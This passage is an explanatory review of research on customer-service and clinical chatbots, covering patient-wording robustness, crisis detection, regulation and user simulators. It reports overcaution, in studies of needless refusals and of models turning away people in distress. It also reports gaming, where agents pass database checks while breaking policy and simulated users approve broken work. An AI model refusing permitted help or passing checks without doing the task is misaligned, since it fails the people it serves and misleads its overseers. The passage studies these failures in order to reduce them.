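A patient's emotions also changed the tone of replies more than their factual content. *DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had 18 models, including GPT-5-mini, explain hospital discharge instructions to simulated patients who were neutral, anxious or evasive. Anxious patients received more supportive replies, but the information was about as accurate and complete. The models had the discharge record throughout and worked through six set topics, so they had little opportunity to miss important facts.

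In *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, Xia (2026) tested the strongest models of November 2026 on 400 real cases from a Shanghai hospital, each written in six styles, including very polite, very anxious, dialect and low-education wording. With the Chinese versions, accuracy across the six styles ranged from 97.9% to 99.1% for GPT-6.2 Astra, from 97.5% to 98.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, and from 96.7% to 97.8% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The English results varied just as little.

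These models made so few errors that a proportional effect would be hard to see. If a patient's wording increased errors by 26%, as it did for the small models, a 2% error rate would rise to only about 2.5%, and Xia treats differences of up to 3 points as equivalent. The cases covered only 35 common conditions, and each model was told which hospital department the patient had visited, so the results may not apply to rarer illnesses.

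Stronger models probably don't fully explain why Xia's results differed from the exam study's. Xia also tested two small models, Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 1.5 4B, which got only 54% to 66% of the Chinese cases right. Their accuracy didn't vary significantly with wording either, although their answers changed so much between identical runs that Xia excluded both models from the main analysis.

Xia suggests that earlier studies found an effect because they used conversations, in which the patient's manner can change what the model asks next. But Singh and colleagues also gave models the whole account at once. A likelier explanation is that the questions in their study were harder and the patients talked about many things besides their symptoms. The shopkeeper, for example, describes his son's worries and the cost of seeing a doctor.

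Xia also found that a poor grading method can make wording seem to matter when it doesn't. Counting standard medical terms in the replies suggested that low-education wording caused a 6.85-point loss of information, but the replies had often kept the patient's own phrase, such as "a heavy pressure in the chest", instead of the technical term. Xia's main measure of similarity between replies also counts shared words, so the diagnoses are stronger evidence than the similarity scores that wording had little effect.

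### When the model has to ask

Models do much worse when they have to get the facts from the patient. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models interview simulated patients based on 1,387 cases. Across versions of a case, the patient had the same illness but differed in education, mood, occupation or command of English.

Every model was 13 to 39 percentage points less accurate when it had to interview the patient than when it received the full record at once. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 31.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 63.5% to 24.7%. Accuracy differed by 7 to 8 points between patients with the least and the most education, so having to interview patients reduced accuracy more than their way of speaking did.

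Many models stopped asking too soon. GPT-4o ended 91% of its interviews before the 20-turn limit and collected about 10% of the information in the record. But longer interviews alone weren't enough, as accuracy usually levelled off after 6 to 12 turns. Kimi-K2.5 asked relatively few questions and still had the best score, 42%. The strongest models of late 2026 weren't among the 15 tested and may be better at choosing what to ask.

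A shop's agent can look up a duplicate payment instead of asking the customer about it. But if a customer writes that a lamp "turned up in a right state", the order record won't show whether it is broken or just dirty, so the agent has to ask.

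## Can a service chatbot tell exaggeration from an emergency?

Current language models rarely refuse a harmless written question because it contains a violent figure of speech. They are less reliable when someone hints at despair, and a model that recognises the hint may still reply badly. Even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms, because so few customers are in danger.

Consider two messages to a bank:

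- "This app is killing me. Third time it's logged me out today."
- "I won't be around for next month's payment. Please don't send the letters to my wife."

The customer with the app problem needs to log in, so it is a false alarm if the chatbot replies with a helpline number and stops helping. The customer who mentions the letters may be moving abroad or may be thinking about suicide. Replying "You can pay early using this link" could miss an emergency. The second customer's message is also calmer, so a bank can't find people in danger just by looking for strong emotion.

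### How detectors work and what defeats them

The simplest detectors search for words such as "kill", "die" and "suicide". They would flag "this app is killing me" and miss the message about the letters. Adding slang to the list helps only a little. It would catch "unalive", which some people write to get past filters, but it would also flag "I'm dead", which usually means that something is funny. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) used a language model to write casual messages that hinted at wanting to disappear without mentioning death directly. A word list would miss most messages like these.

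Clinicians listen for less obvious signs, such as feeling like a burden on others or feeling cut off from them, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer from the non-profit Partnership on AI (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026). The request about the letters might be a sign of feeling like a burden.

A trained classifier raises an alert when a message's score passes a threshold. *FigSIM* (Chen, Carrotte and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial or open moderation systems on 1,049 memes from a Reddit forum about suicide. The systems flagged 14% to 30% of the memes that annotators had rated as showing no suicidal thoughts, but only 50% to 56% of those about planning a suicide. Microsoft's Azure system tended to give figurative memes lower scores than literal ones of the same severity. Memes are an unusually hard test, so these rates won't match those in a bank's chat window. But the systems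 both raised false alarms and missed memes about planning a suicide, so moving the threshold would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

The language model that writes the replies can also do the detecting. It reads the whole message, so it can use "logged me out" to interpret "killing me". But its judgement depends on its instructions. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) describes a system that includes a model instructed to label anything ambiguous as suicidal. The instructions list "I can't take this anymore" as a warning sign, but a customer might easily write that after an hour on hold. A bank could make the opposite mistake by telling its model to discuss only banking, since the model might then ignore a disclosure of suicidal thoughts as off-topic.

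### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that 1 message in 1,000 signals real danger, and that a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million messages, it would catch 950 of the 1,000 real cases. It would also flag 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless messages. The share of alerts that are real is therefore

950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 9%.

More generally, if p is the share of messages that signal danger, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless messages that it flags, then

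share of alerts that are real = sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

| Messages that signal danger | Caught | Harmless messages flagged | Real alerts per million messages | False alerts per million messages | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 95% | 1% | 475 | 9,995 | 5% |
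| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 1% |

The share of flagged messages that are real emergencies depends mostly on the number of false alarms, and catching more of the real cases hardly changes it. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but will usually miss more people in danger.

The 1-in-2,000 row matches the estimate in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It warns that these estimates could change materially, because small differences in measurement matter when the events are so rare. The rate for a shop's chatbot is probably lower, since people tell ChatGPT more about their private lives.

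If a bank received a million messages a month and a trained person spent ten minutes on each alert, the detector in the top row would create about 1,800 hours of work a month. That would occupy 11 full-time staff, and false alarms would take up the time of about ten of them. Staff who see ten false alarms for every real one may also start to skim the alerts.

### A first reply that suits both customers

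With so many false alarms, an alert alone shouldn't lead to a call to the police or a frozen account. Even when the danger is real, emergency intervention can cause harm. People Saltz and Leibowicz consulted said intervention is often fraught for groups at higher risk of police violence, and that some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in hospital against their will.

Asking whether a message is serious does much less harm than misjudging it. Some crisis services use a method called Question, Persuade, Refer, which members of the public can also learn. The person using it asks whether someone is thinking of hurting themselves, encourages them to accept help, and directs them to it. One participant in the consultation asked whether chatbots could play this role.

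The bank's chatbot might write, "I can help with the letters. You also said you won't be around next month. Are you thinking about ending your life? If you are, you can call or text 988 now, and I can ask someone from our team to join us." (988 is the US crisis line.) A customer who is moving abroad might be startled by the question but can easily explain. The app message doesn't need such a question because its meaning is clear.

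The customer's answer also works as a second test. Suppose it rules out 90% of the false alarms, and 90% of the customers in danger say yes. Staff would receive 1,854 alerts per million messages instead of 10,940, and 46% would be real. But 95 customers in danger would say no, so the chatbot should give the crisis number along with the question.

How the chatbot refers someone also matters. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that ending the conversation and displaying a helpline number may not be adequate support. They cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety that found a "warm handoff", in which one helper connects the person directly to the next, worked significantly better than an electronic referral. At a bank, this could mean bringing in an operator who has already read the conversation, so the customer doesn't have to explain again.

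### Tests of needless refusal

Models sometimes refuse to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, a kind of false alarm that researchers have studied for years. *XSTest* (2023), an early test for this, has a category for figurative language. It also includes questions that really are dangerous, because a model that never refused would get a perfect score on the harmless ones. GPT-4 refused all 25 of the dangerous questions in the figurative category, while one version of Mistral fully refused only two.

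Good models now make few such mistakes with written messages. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on thousands of harmless prompts from existing tests, and found that scores on the classic tests were close to the maximum. A company therefore won't learn much by running these tests on a leading model, but a smaller model or an added safety filter could still fail them.

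The question is less settled for speech. *AOR-Bench* (2026) gave audio models spoken questions that sounded harmful but weren't. Gemini 2.5 refused 66.2% of them on average and Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8%. The questions were meant to provoke refusals, so the rate on ordinary calls would be much lower. Every model refused less often when it also received a written description of the background. An automated phone line could supply a similar description, such as a note that the caller has just reported a fault with the app.

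### Does recognising distress lead to a better reply?

Models from 2025 improved considerably at answering people in distress. In OpenAI's tests on 630 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. On a separate set of conversations, an automatic grader judged 91% of the updated model's answers acceptable, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the 9% judged unacceptable isn't the failure rate in ordinary use. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental health topics they graded, so some of their grades are open to dispute.

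A bank that builds a chatbot on the model behind ChatGPT won't necessarily get all of ChatGPT's protections. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which apply safety guidelines more consistently. That routing is part of the ChatGPT product, so the bank would have to build its own. Saltz and Leibowicz note that Meta likewise leaves it to developers to turn on blocking or crisis banners for its Llama models.

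Detecting a crisis can even make the reply worse if the model has no good way to respond. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, from small open models to Gemini 3.8 Flash, on about 3,200 posts from datasets on suicide and self-harm. Phi-4-mini refused to engage with 21% to 28% of the posts, while five models almost never refused. But many replies had other faults, such as ignoring what the person had disclosed or giving false information. Depending on the model and dataset, 13% to 64% of replies had at least one fault.

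The researchers then told the models what a classifier or human annotator had found in each post. The models with the highest refusal rates refused less often. But on the Reddit posts, the share of faulty replies rose significantly for four of the eight models and fell significantly for none. GPT-4o-mini's share rose from 39% to 57%. On posts from X, Gemma 3 27B overlooked people's distress less often, but the share of its replies with inaccurate information rose from 14% to 63%. The inaccuracies included irrelevant or untrustworthy support services.

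Instructions written with clinicians worked much better. They set out three levels of concern and explained how to acknowledge the disclosure, check the person's immediate safety and point them to help at each level. At the lowest level, the model is told to show empathy without escalating unnecessarily. These instructions significantly reduced faulty replies in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. When the models received both the label and the instructions, only 2% to 7% of replies had a fault. GPT-5-nano graded the replies, so the study can't show that they would help anyone. Still, the results give a company good reason to send its model instructions with every alert, rather than just a warning label.

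Goel and colleagues also looked inside the models to find out why they refused. They took the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, leaving out anything about suicide. This gives a direction, d, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from the model's activity, h:

h′ = h − (h · d)d.

Phi-4-mini's explicit refusals of the Reddit posts fell from 19.7% to 0.5%, in a sample chosen to include every post it had refused. This suggests that some models turn away people in distress partly through the same mechanism that makes them reject harmful requests. But the share of faulty replies rose from 44.7% to 71.4%, so preventing a model from refusing isn't enough to make it helpful.

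A chatbot can sound warm and still be unsafe. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes two conversations in which simulated users disclosed suicidal plans to companion chatbots already on the market. Neither chatbot gave a crisis contact, and one responded to the preparations with warm approval. Real users may not want that warmth. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people with recent mental health problems and found that they preferred honesty.

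These studies all used general models, companion apps or social media posts. None tested a bank's or shop's chatbot, where the disclosure might be one sentence in a message about a bill.

### What regulators expect for vulnerable customers

Banks in Britain must do more than answer customers' questions. *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021), from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, asks firms to understand these customers' needs. Since July 2023, the FCA's Consumer Duty has also required firms to work towards good results for all customers, including vulnerable ones, as its *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025) explains. This duty presumably still applies when customers reach a chatbot before a member of staff.

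Waiting for customers to explain their situation won't be enough. FCA research reported in MoneyAge's *FCA encourages vulnerable customers to 'open up' to firms* found that only 42% of vulnerable customers had told their provider about their circumstances. Grant Thornton's *Vulnerable customers* reports that some worried about being offered a worse deal, and that the FCA has highlighted AI as a good way to help identify vulnerability.

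There is some evidence that banks can tell exaggeration from an emergency. *What connects broccoli, AI and good practice?* (Stevens, 2026) reports that mystery shoppers for the charity Money and Mental Health found some banks spotting signs of vulnerability and getting customers to the right team faster. But this doesn't show whether a chatbot or a person spotted the signs. A bank also has to decide whether to record an alert on the customer's account, and a false alert could do lasting harm.

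### Do companion chatbot laws cover customer service?

Laws that require chatbots to respond to suicide risk mostly don't cover customer service bots. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicide and self-harm that includes referring users to crisis services, but it exempts any bot "used only for customer service". Adam's Law, which California passed in September 2026 to protect children, keeps that exemption, according to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026). Washington State's companion chatbot law, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar exemption, according to the National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026).

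Because of the word "only", a shop's assistant that remembers customers and chats about their day might count as a companion. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* that California's definition could cover some website chatbots and virtual assistants.

California also has a new law specifically for customer service chatbots, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026). Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must let customers ask for a person during business hours. They must make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. The law contains no crisis protocol. A company could comply by offering the customer who wrote about the letters a call the next day. If the message arrived at two in the morning, the company wouldn't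 have to offer a person at all.

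## Can simulated customers expose the failures before launch?

Simulated customers can expose many failures before launch, but agents usually do better with them than with real people. The usual simulated customers are polite, volunteer details and tolerate mistakes. Researchers have since built more difficult ones, and agents score lower with them, sometimes much lower. Weak agents account for part of that drop, but some of it probably occurs because the simulated customers never state their request properly.

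A user simulator is a language model that plays the customer in a test conversation. It reacts to what the agent writes, unlike the validated rewrites that Chen and colleagues gave to email agents. A simulator can therefore test whether an agent asks for a missing order number, or gives in to a customer who keeps pressing for a refund.

### How tau-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) sets up an imaginary shop and an imaginary airline, and many later tests follow its design. The agent receives a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records. GPT-4 plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see.

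In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. In the instruction, she is also in debt, sad and "very brief".

When the customer ends the conversation, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct result. However friendly the agent is, it passes this task only if it has recorded the return, changed nothing else, and included both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64, in its replies.

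The check doesn't cover how the agent reached the result. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that returned the bottle without asking for confirmation would break the shop's policy and still pass. The expected results also have to be right, and some were wrong in the airline test that Kirgis and colleagues repaired.

The 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks can each run many times. If an agent passes c of n attempts at a task, the chance that k attempts chosen at random all pass is

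C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The average over all tasks is called pass^k. An agent that passes 6 of 8 attempts has a 54% chance of passing two in a row and a 21% chance of passing four. GPT-4o, the best of the models that the researchers tested, passed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. The instructions and the database were the same each time, so small differences in what the two models wrote were enough to change the outcome.

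### Why the customer's manner affects the score

Suppose a shop tests its agent on the double charge for order 4471. One simulated customer opens with a name, the order number and a request to refund the second payment. Another writes only "you charged me twice". Both conversations should leave the database in the same final state, but only the second tests whether the agent can find the order. If the agent then picks the wrong payment, a patient customer will point out the error, while an irritated one may leave.

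An agent's score depends partly on the model that simulates the customer, as Singh and colleagues showed when they tested with a different one. They compared 12 agent benchmarks and found that the customer's emotions affect the conversation in only three, including their own.

### What happened when people replaced the simulator

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* measured the effect of using a model as the customer by putting people in its place. In all, 451 adults in the United States took part, and three people attempted each of the 165 tasks. They read the simulator's instruction, played the customer in a chat window, and then rated the agent, GPT-5.2. The researchers also ran the same tasks with 31 different models as the customer. People and GPT-4o wrote very differently:

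| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite word such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest trying something else | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a person and GPT-4o each played a customer who wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, postcode and order number, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later answered "I am not sure" when asked to identify the order. GPT-4o gave the name and postcode in full sentences and said right away that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person needed eight.

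The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. A company that used the easiest simulator would have underestimated the agent's failure rate by about two-fifths (22.2% instead of 36.4%).

When four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation played the customer, agent success rates were below 63.6%. The researchers attributed this to poor role-playing rather than realism, so a simulator that makes an agent fail more often isn't necessarily more like a customer. One of the four, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

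The human figure isn't exact either. People playing a role can mistype details they would know by heart in real life, which may have lowered the agent's score. But the participants hadn't actually lost any money, so they may have been more patient than real customers.

### The realism index

The researchers combined six scores, each from 0 to 100, into one measure of how closely a simulator resembles people:

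index = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + (1 − ECE) × 100 + Eval) / 6.

D1 to D4 cover style, how the customer gives out information, clarifying questions, and reactions to errors. Each is an average over several features, such as the share of short messages. For a feature with value M for the simulator and H for people, the score is

2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100.

Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages are short, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives it a score of about 7. ECE measures how much the agent's success rate with the simulator differs from its rate with people, across five levels of task difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

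DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model from 2025, had the highest index of any model tested, 76.0. When the researchers compared one group of people with another, the index was 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7.

The index compares averages, so a simulator that is always moderately polite could match a population in which some customers are courteous and others are rude. It also counts certain words and phrases regardless of context, so "unacceptable" raises the score for reactions to errors even if the agent hasn't made one. The index is therefore better for spotting an obviously unrealistic simulator than for confirming that one is realistic.

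### Automated ratings were too favourable

Many companies also have a language model rate their test conversations. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the people who had taken part in them, it rated the experience much higher than they did. Its ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher by 55% of the scale, and its overall scores by 18%. It also overestimated how willing people would be to use the agent again. However, it rated task completion slightly lower than they did.

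People often disagreed with the database check too. They considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and rated 33% of those that passed as failures or only partial successes. The researchers conclude that a pass-or-fail result misses much of what matters to customers.

That is true, but people's judgements aren't a safe replacement. A customer can't see the database, so some of those 70.6% may have believed a refund was coming when the agent had never issued it. In others, the agent may have found an acceptable solution that the answer key didn't include. Someone would have to read the conversations alongside the records to tell these cases apart. Some of the passes that people marked down were probably correct refusals, because the check also passed 81% of the conversations that people described as blocked by company policy.

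Telling the simulator to behave more like a person can make it less realistic. On 50 tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did and expressed emotion less often than before. Its realism index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This small experiment tested only one set of instructions, so a better prompt might work, but a company can't assume that telling a model to "act like an angry customer" will make it behave like one.

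### Steering a model towards impatience

He, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents*, changed the simulator's internal activity instead of its instructions. Their method, TraitBasis, starts with pairs of replies to the same message, one impatient and one not. The researchers run both through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, and average its activity over the words of each reply. The direction for impatience is the average difference:

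v = (1/n) × Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻),

where aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the averages for the impatient and the neutral reply in pair i. Averaging over several pairs cancels most of what the replies differ in besides impatience. Four pairs were enough. While the model then plays the customer, the method adds this direction to its activity, h, as it writes each word:

h′ = h + αv.

A larger α makes the customer more impatient. The researchers made similar directions for confusion, scepticism and incoherence, and they can add several at once.

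TraitBasis kept simulated customers in character for longer than written instructions alone. When GPT-4.1 played customers from written instructions, human annotators found that the trait had faded by the end of 94.3% of ten-turn conversations. With TraitBasis, the trait stayed equally strong in 24.8% and grew stronger in 52.4%. A simulated angry customer who calms down after two messages reveals little about how a model handles people who stay upset.

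He et al. then used the steered customers in τ-Trait, an extension of τ-bench that adds telecom and telehealth tasks. The table gives the percentage change in each agent's score, averaged over the four traits.

| Service | GLM-4.5 | GPT-4o | Kimi K2 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | −13.2 | −5.7 | −8.7 | −20.4 |
| Shop | −2.1 | −28.1 | −30.0 | −39.6 |
| Telecom and telehealth | −5.5 | −12.8 | −12.2 | −19.9 |

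The abstract reports average losses of 4% to 20%, but several of the shop averages were larger. The worst single result was a 62.6% loss for GPT-5 with impatient shop customers, and Kimi K2 had a 45.7% loss with confused ones. No trait was the worst for every agent, so a company that tested only impatience could miss a serious weakness with confused customers. All four agents date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may cope better.

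### Did the agent fail, or did the customer?

A small model that is steered while playing the customer may leave out facts that the task requires. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B was about as easy to serve as GPT-4o. A GPT-4o agent completed 55% of the shop tasks when Llama played the customer and 60% when GPT-4o did. But this comparison can't show whether the steered Llama still conveyed everything in its instruction.

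One published conversation shows the difficulty. The customer is supposed to ask the airline to move all his business-class bookings to economy, and his instruction describes him as a bit angry but willing to cooperate. The steered customer asks why he should bother giving any details, then provides his user ID but says he won't cooperate any further. The agent eventually reports that it has moved one booking to economy, and the customer ends the conversation. With the ordinary simulator, the agent found five such bookings and asked whether to change them all.

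The customer was less cooperative than his instruction required, which made the test harder than its designers intended. But the agent also made mistakes. It had the user ID, which should have let it look up the other bookings, and its tool call for the one it "moved" still specified business class. A real customer who was impatient might well have left at the same point, so the conversation reveals a real weakness in the agent, although we can't tell from it how much of the average loss came from agents' mistakes.

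The paper's contact address is at Collinear AI, which works on testing agents and so has a commercial interest in showing that they are fragile. The code is public, so others can check the conversations.

### Difficult customers who still give all the facts

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, kept the simulated customer's behaviour separate from the facts it had to provide. They divided each customer's goal into pieces of information, and a second model tracked which pieces the customer had given. If the customer tried to leave early, the system made it supply the rest. A final check rejected any conversation that still lacked a piece, and the researchers ran it again.

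The simulated customers were difficult in four ways. Some asked for services the agent couldn't provide, and some drifted onto unrelated topics and complained if the agent ignored them. Some became angry after a failure or delay, and some sent very short or unfinished messages, such as "Book train, 2". The table shows the percentage of τ-bench tasks that three agents completed.

| Agent | Cooperative | Unavailable service | Unrelated topics | Impatient | Incomplete messages |
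|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5 | 41.7 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.4 | 36.8 | 32.3 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.8 | 18.5 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 16.4 |

Simulated customers who raised unrelated topics did the most harm, lowering success by an average of 29% relative to cooperative customers across five agents and two benchmarks. Impatient customers lowered it by about 11%. For GPT-4.1-mini, the best agent in the study, impatience made almost no difference on τ-bench.

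This is far from the 62.6% loss in τ-Trait. The agents differ, and so do the "impatient" customers, who here lost their temper only after something had gone wrong. But the contrast also suggests that missing facts cause much of the damage when customers are impatient. The online shopping tests by Wang and colleagues suggested the same.

Some agents also handled anger badly, apologising far more often to impatient customers. Each apology used up one of the 30 steps the test allowed, and the agents that apologised most tended to lose the most performance. A live chat has no such limit, but a customer who wants a refund may still leave after several apologies.

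Impatience and incomplete messages each lowered GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on τ-bench by less than half a percentage point, but when simulated customers combined the two, it fell from 45.5% to 38.1%. An upset customer typing on a phone will often do both, so testing each behaviour separately can miss the problem.

Shim and colleagues removed eight tasks from their experiment in which transferring the customer to a human operator was the right answer, because agents transferred difficult customers too readily. A company with human operators should restore those tasks and count the unnecessary transfers, since each one takes up an operator's time.

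In tests with the same simulator, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, trained only on conversations with cooperative customers completed 91.6% of booking tasks for such customers, but 73.0% when messages were incomplete and 61.2% when customers asked for unavailable services. Adding conversations with difficult customers to the training raised completion to 78.4% for incomplete messages and 85.7% for unavailable services, without lowering the rate for cooperative customers.

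### Learning the customers from real conversations

In the experiments so far, researchers decided in advance what makes a customer difficult. *Persona Policies*, the method in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), instead starts from how people behaved in the 495 human conversations from the study with 451 participants.

For each task, a short program writes several sets of customer instructions, which a simulator follows. The method scores the program on realism and coverage. For realism, a classifier estimates how likely each conversation is to involve a real person, based on 19 features such as message length and how often the customer pushes back. The coverage score uses the distance from each human conversation to the nearest simulated one, and from each simulated conversation to the nearest human one. Ten identical customers would do badly on the first distance even if each was perfectly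 realistic.

A language model reads the scores and some of the conversations, edits the program, and tries again, up to 70 times. The instructions became more specific over time. The first version used general labels such as "terse". Later ones told the customer to leave the order number out of the opening message, or to answer only one of the agent's questions at a time.

To check the result, 16 people read 87 conversations and judged whether the customer was human. They said yes for 80.4% of the new simulated customers, 80.0% of the real people, and 46.5% of the standard simulator's customers.

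The researchers then tested whether training with varied simulated customers produces a better agent. They trained two copies of Gemma 4 31B, an open model, on the same amount of data. One copy was trained on successful conversations with the standard simulator, and the other on a mixture that included the new personas. Then 36 people held 239 live chats with the two agents, without knowing which one they were talking to.

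| | Standard training | Varied personas |
|---|---|---|
| Completed tasks | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Tasks the customer thought were complete | 56.0% | 62.6% |
| Unwanted actions | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

The 23% improvement that the paper reports for the first result is a relative increase. The absolute increase is 6.9 percentage points, or about eight chats if each agent had 120. A difference that small could easily arise by chance, although the researchers estimate that the odds of success doubled once they accounted for differences between tasks. The fall in unwanted actions is somewhat stronger evidence. If the agent had simply done less, completed tasks would have fallen too, but they didn't.

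With both agents, people thought far more tasks were complete than really were. A company that relied on customers' reports would have missed many of the failures.

The live chats also weren't entirely natural, because the website revealed each customer's details gradually and displayed optional suggestions for what to write next. The experiment shows that the personas were useful for training, but not that an agent's score with them predicts its score with people.

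### Customers who give up

In τ-bench, the simulated customer has an assigned goal and no reason to abandon it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulators with people who could lose interest. It used 2,790 sales chats between an AI agent and parents on a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment.

Chen gave a simulator a parent's profile and a real conversation up to a certain point, then asked it for the parent's next message. Another model rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, but only 13.5% of the simulated ones did. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked "How much?"

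The simulator placed eventual non-buyers 0.40 points too high on average, and buyers 0.09 points too high. After Chen told it that it could be uninterested or impatient, it placed non-buyers 0.10 points too high and buyers 0.19 points too low. Because the gap between the two errors hardly changed, from 0.31 to 0.29 points, Chen concludes that instructions can't fix the problem.

That conclusion seems too strong. The simulator's input didn't show whether a parent would eventually pay, while the real parents knew their own budget and interest. Without that information, even an ideal simulator would make people who were about to leave look a little too keen and future buyers a little too reluctant, and this pattern appeared after the new instruction. Averaged across both groups, the error had almost disappeared. For a test, it may be enough that the right share of simulated customers give up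 for realistic reasons.

The reasons were still wrong in the standard version. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated parents considered the offer, compared with 45% of real ones. A company that tuned its agent on these simulated customers would overestimate how well pressure works. A shop might similarly overestimate how patiently customers will answer a fourth question about their refund.

Simulated customers can be too reluctant as well as too willing. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used real chats between merchants' service agents and customers of a mobile app, in which 51% of customers left their contact details. When general models played the customers, the share ranged from 6% to 80% across models. A simulator that the researchers trained on 8,040 real conversations matched customers' decisions better, so a company with enough transcripts may benefit from training its own.

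### Pushing back for the wrong reasons

A customer who believes the return period is 30 days may keep insisting after the agent says it's 14. A simulated customer has to do the same to test whether the agent holds firm. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used real ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot had either challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. GPT-6 Luna, playing the same users, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

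The simulator was apparently reacting to whether the chatbot was right. After a challenge, it pushed back 49% of the time when another model judged the chatbot's position incorrect, and 21% of the time when that model judged the position correct. Real users pushed back 24% and 19% of the time. Luna sometimes disputed the belief it was supposed to hold. A simulated customer like this might accept the 14-day rule as soon as the agent states it correctly, so the agent would never face the pressure that leads to an improper refund.

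Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did better on this point. Much as people do, they pushed back more after challenges than after endorsements, but they pushed back far too often overall. None of these conversations came from customer service, where people have money at stake and may insist more.

### Can realism scores detect a bad simulator?

A company could try to catch such faults by scoring its simulator for realism before using it. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether such scores work by introducing ten faults into simulators, such as pursuing the wrong goal, switching language, favouring one agent, and approving broken work. They then checked whether each set of realism measures gave the damaged version a lower score.

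Three earlier sets of measures detected five or six of the ten faults, but the behavioural part of the index from the study with 451 people detected none. Some scores rose when simulated users approved broken work, perhaps because an agreeable user looks consistent. The conversations were about building things such as web apps and games, so the index may work better on the airline and shop tasks it was designed for.

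The researchers' measures detected all ten faults, but the researchers had designed those faults themselves. Their measures of group behaviour could not distinguish a sound group from one in which half of the simulated users approved broken work. They detected this fault only when every user had it.

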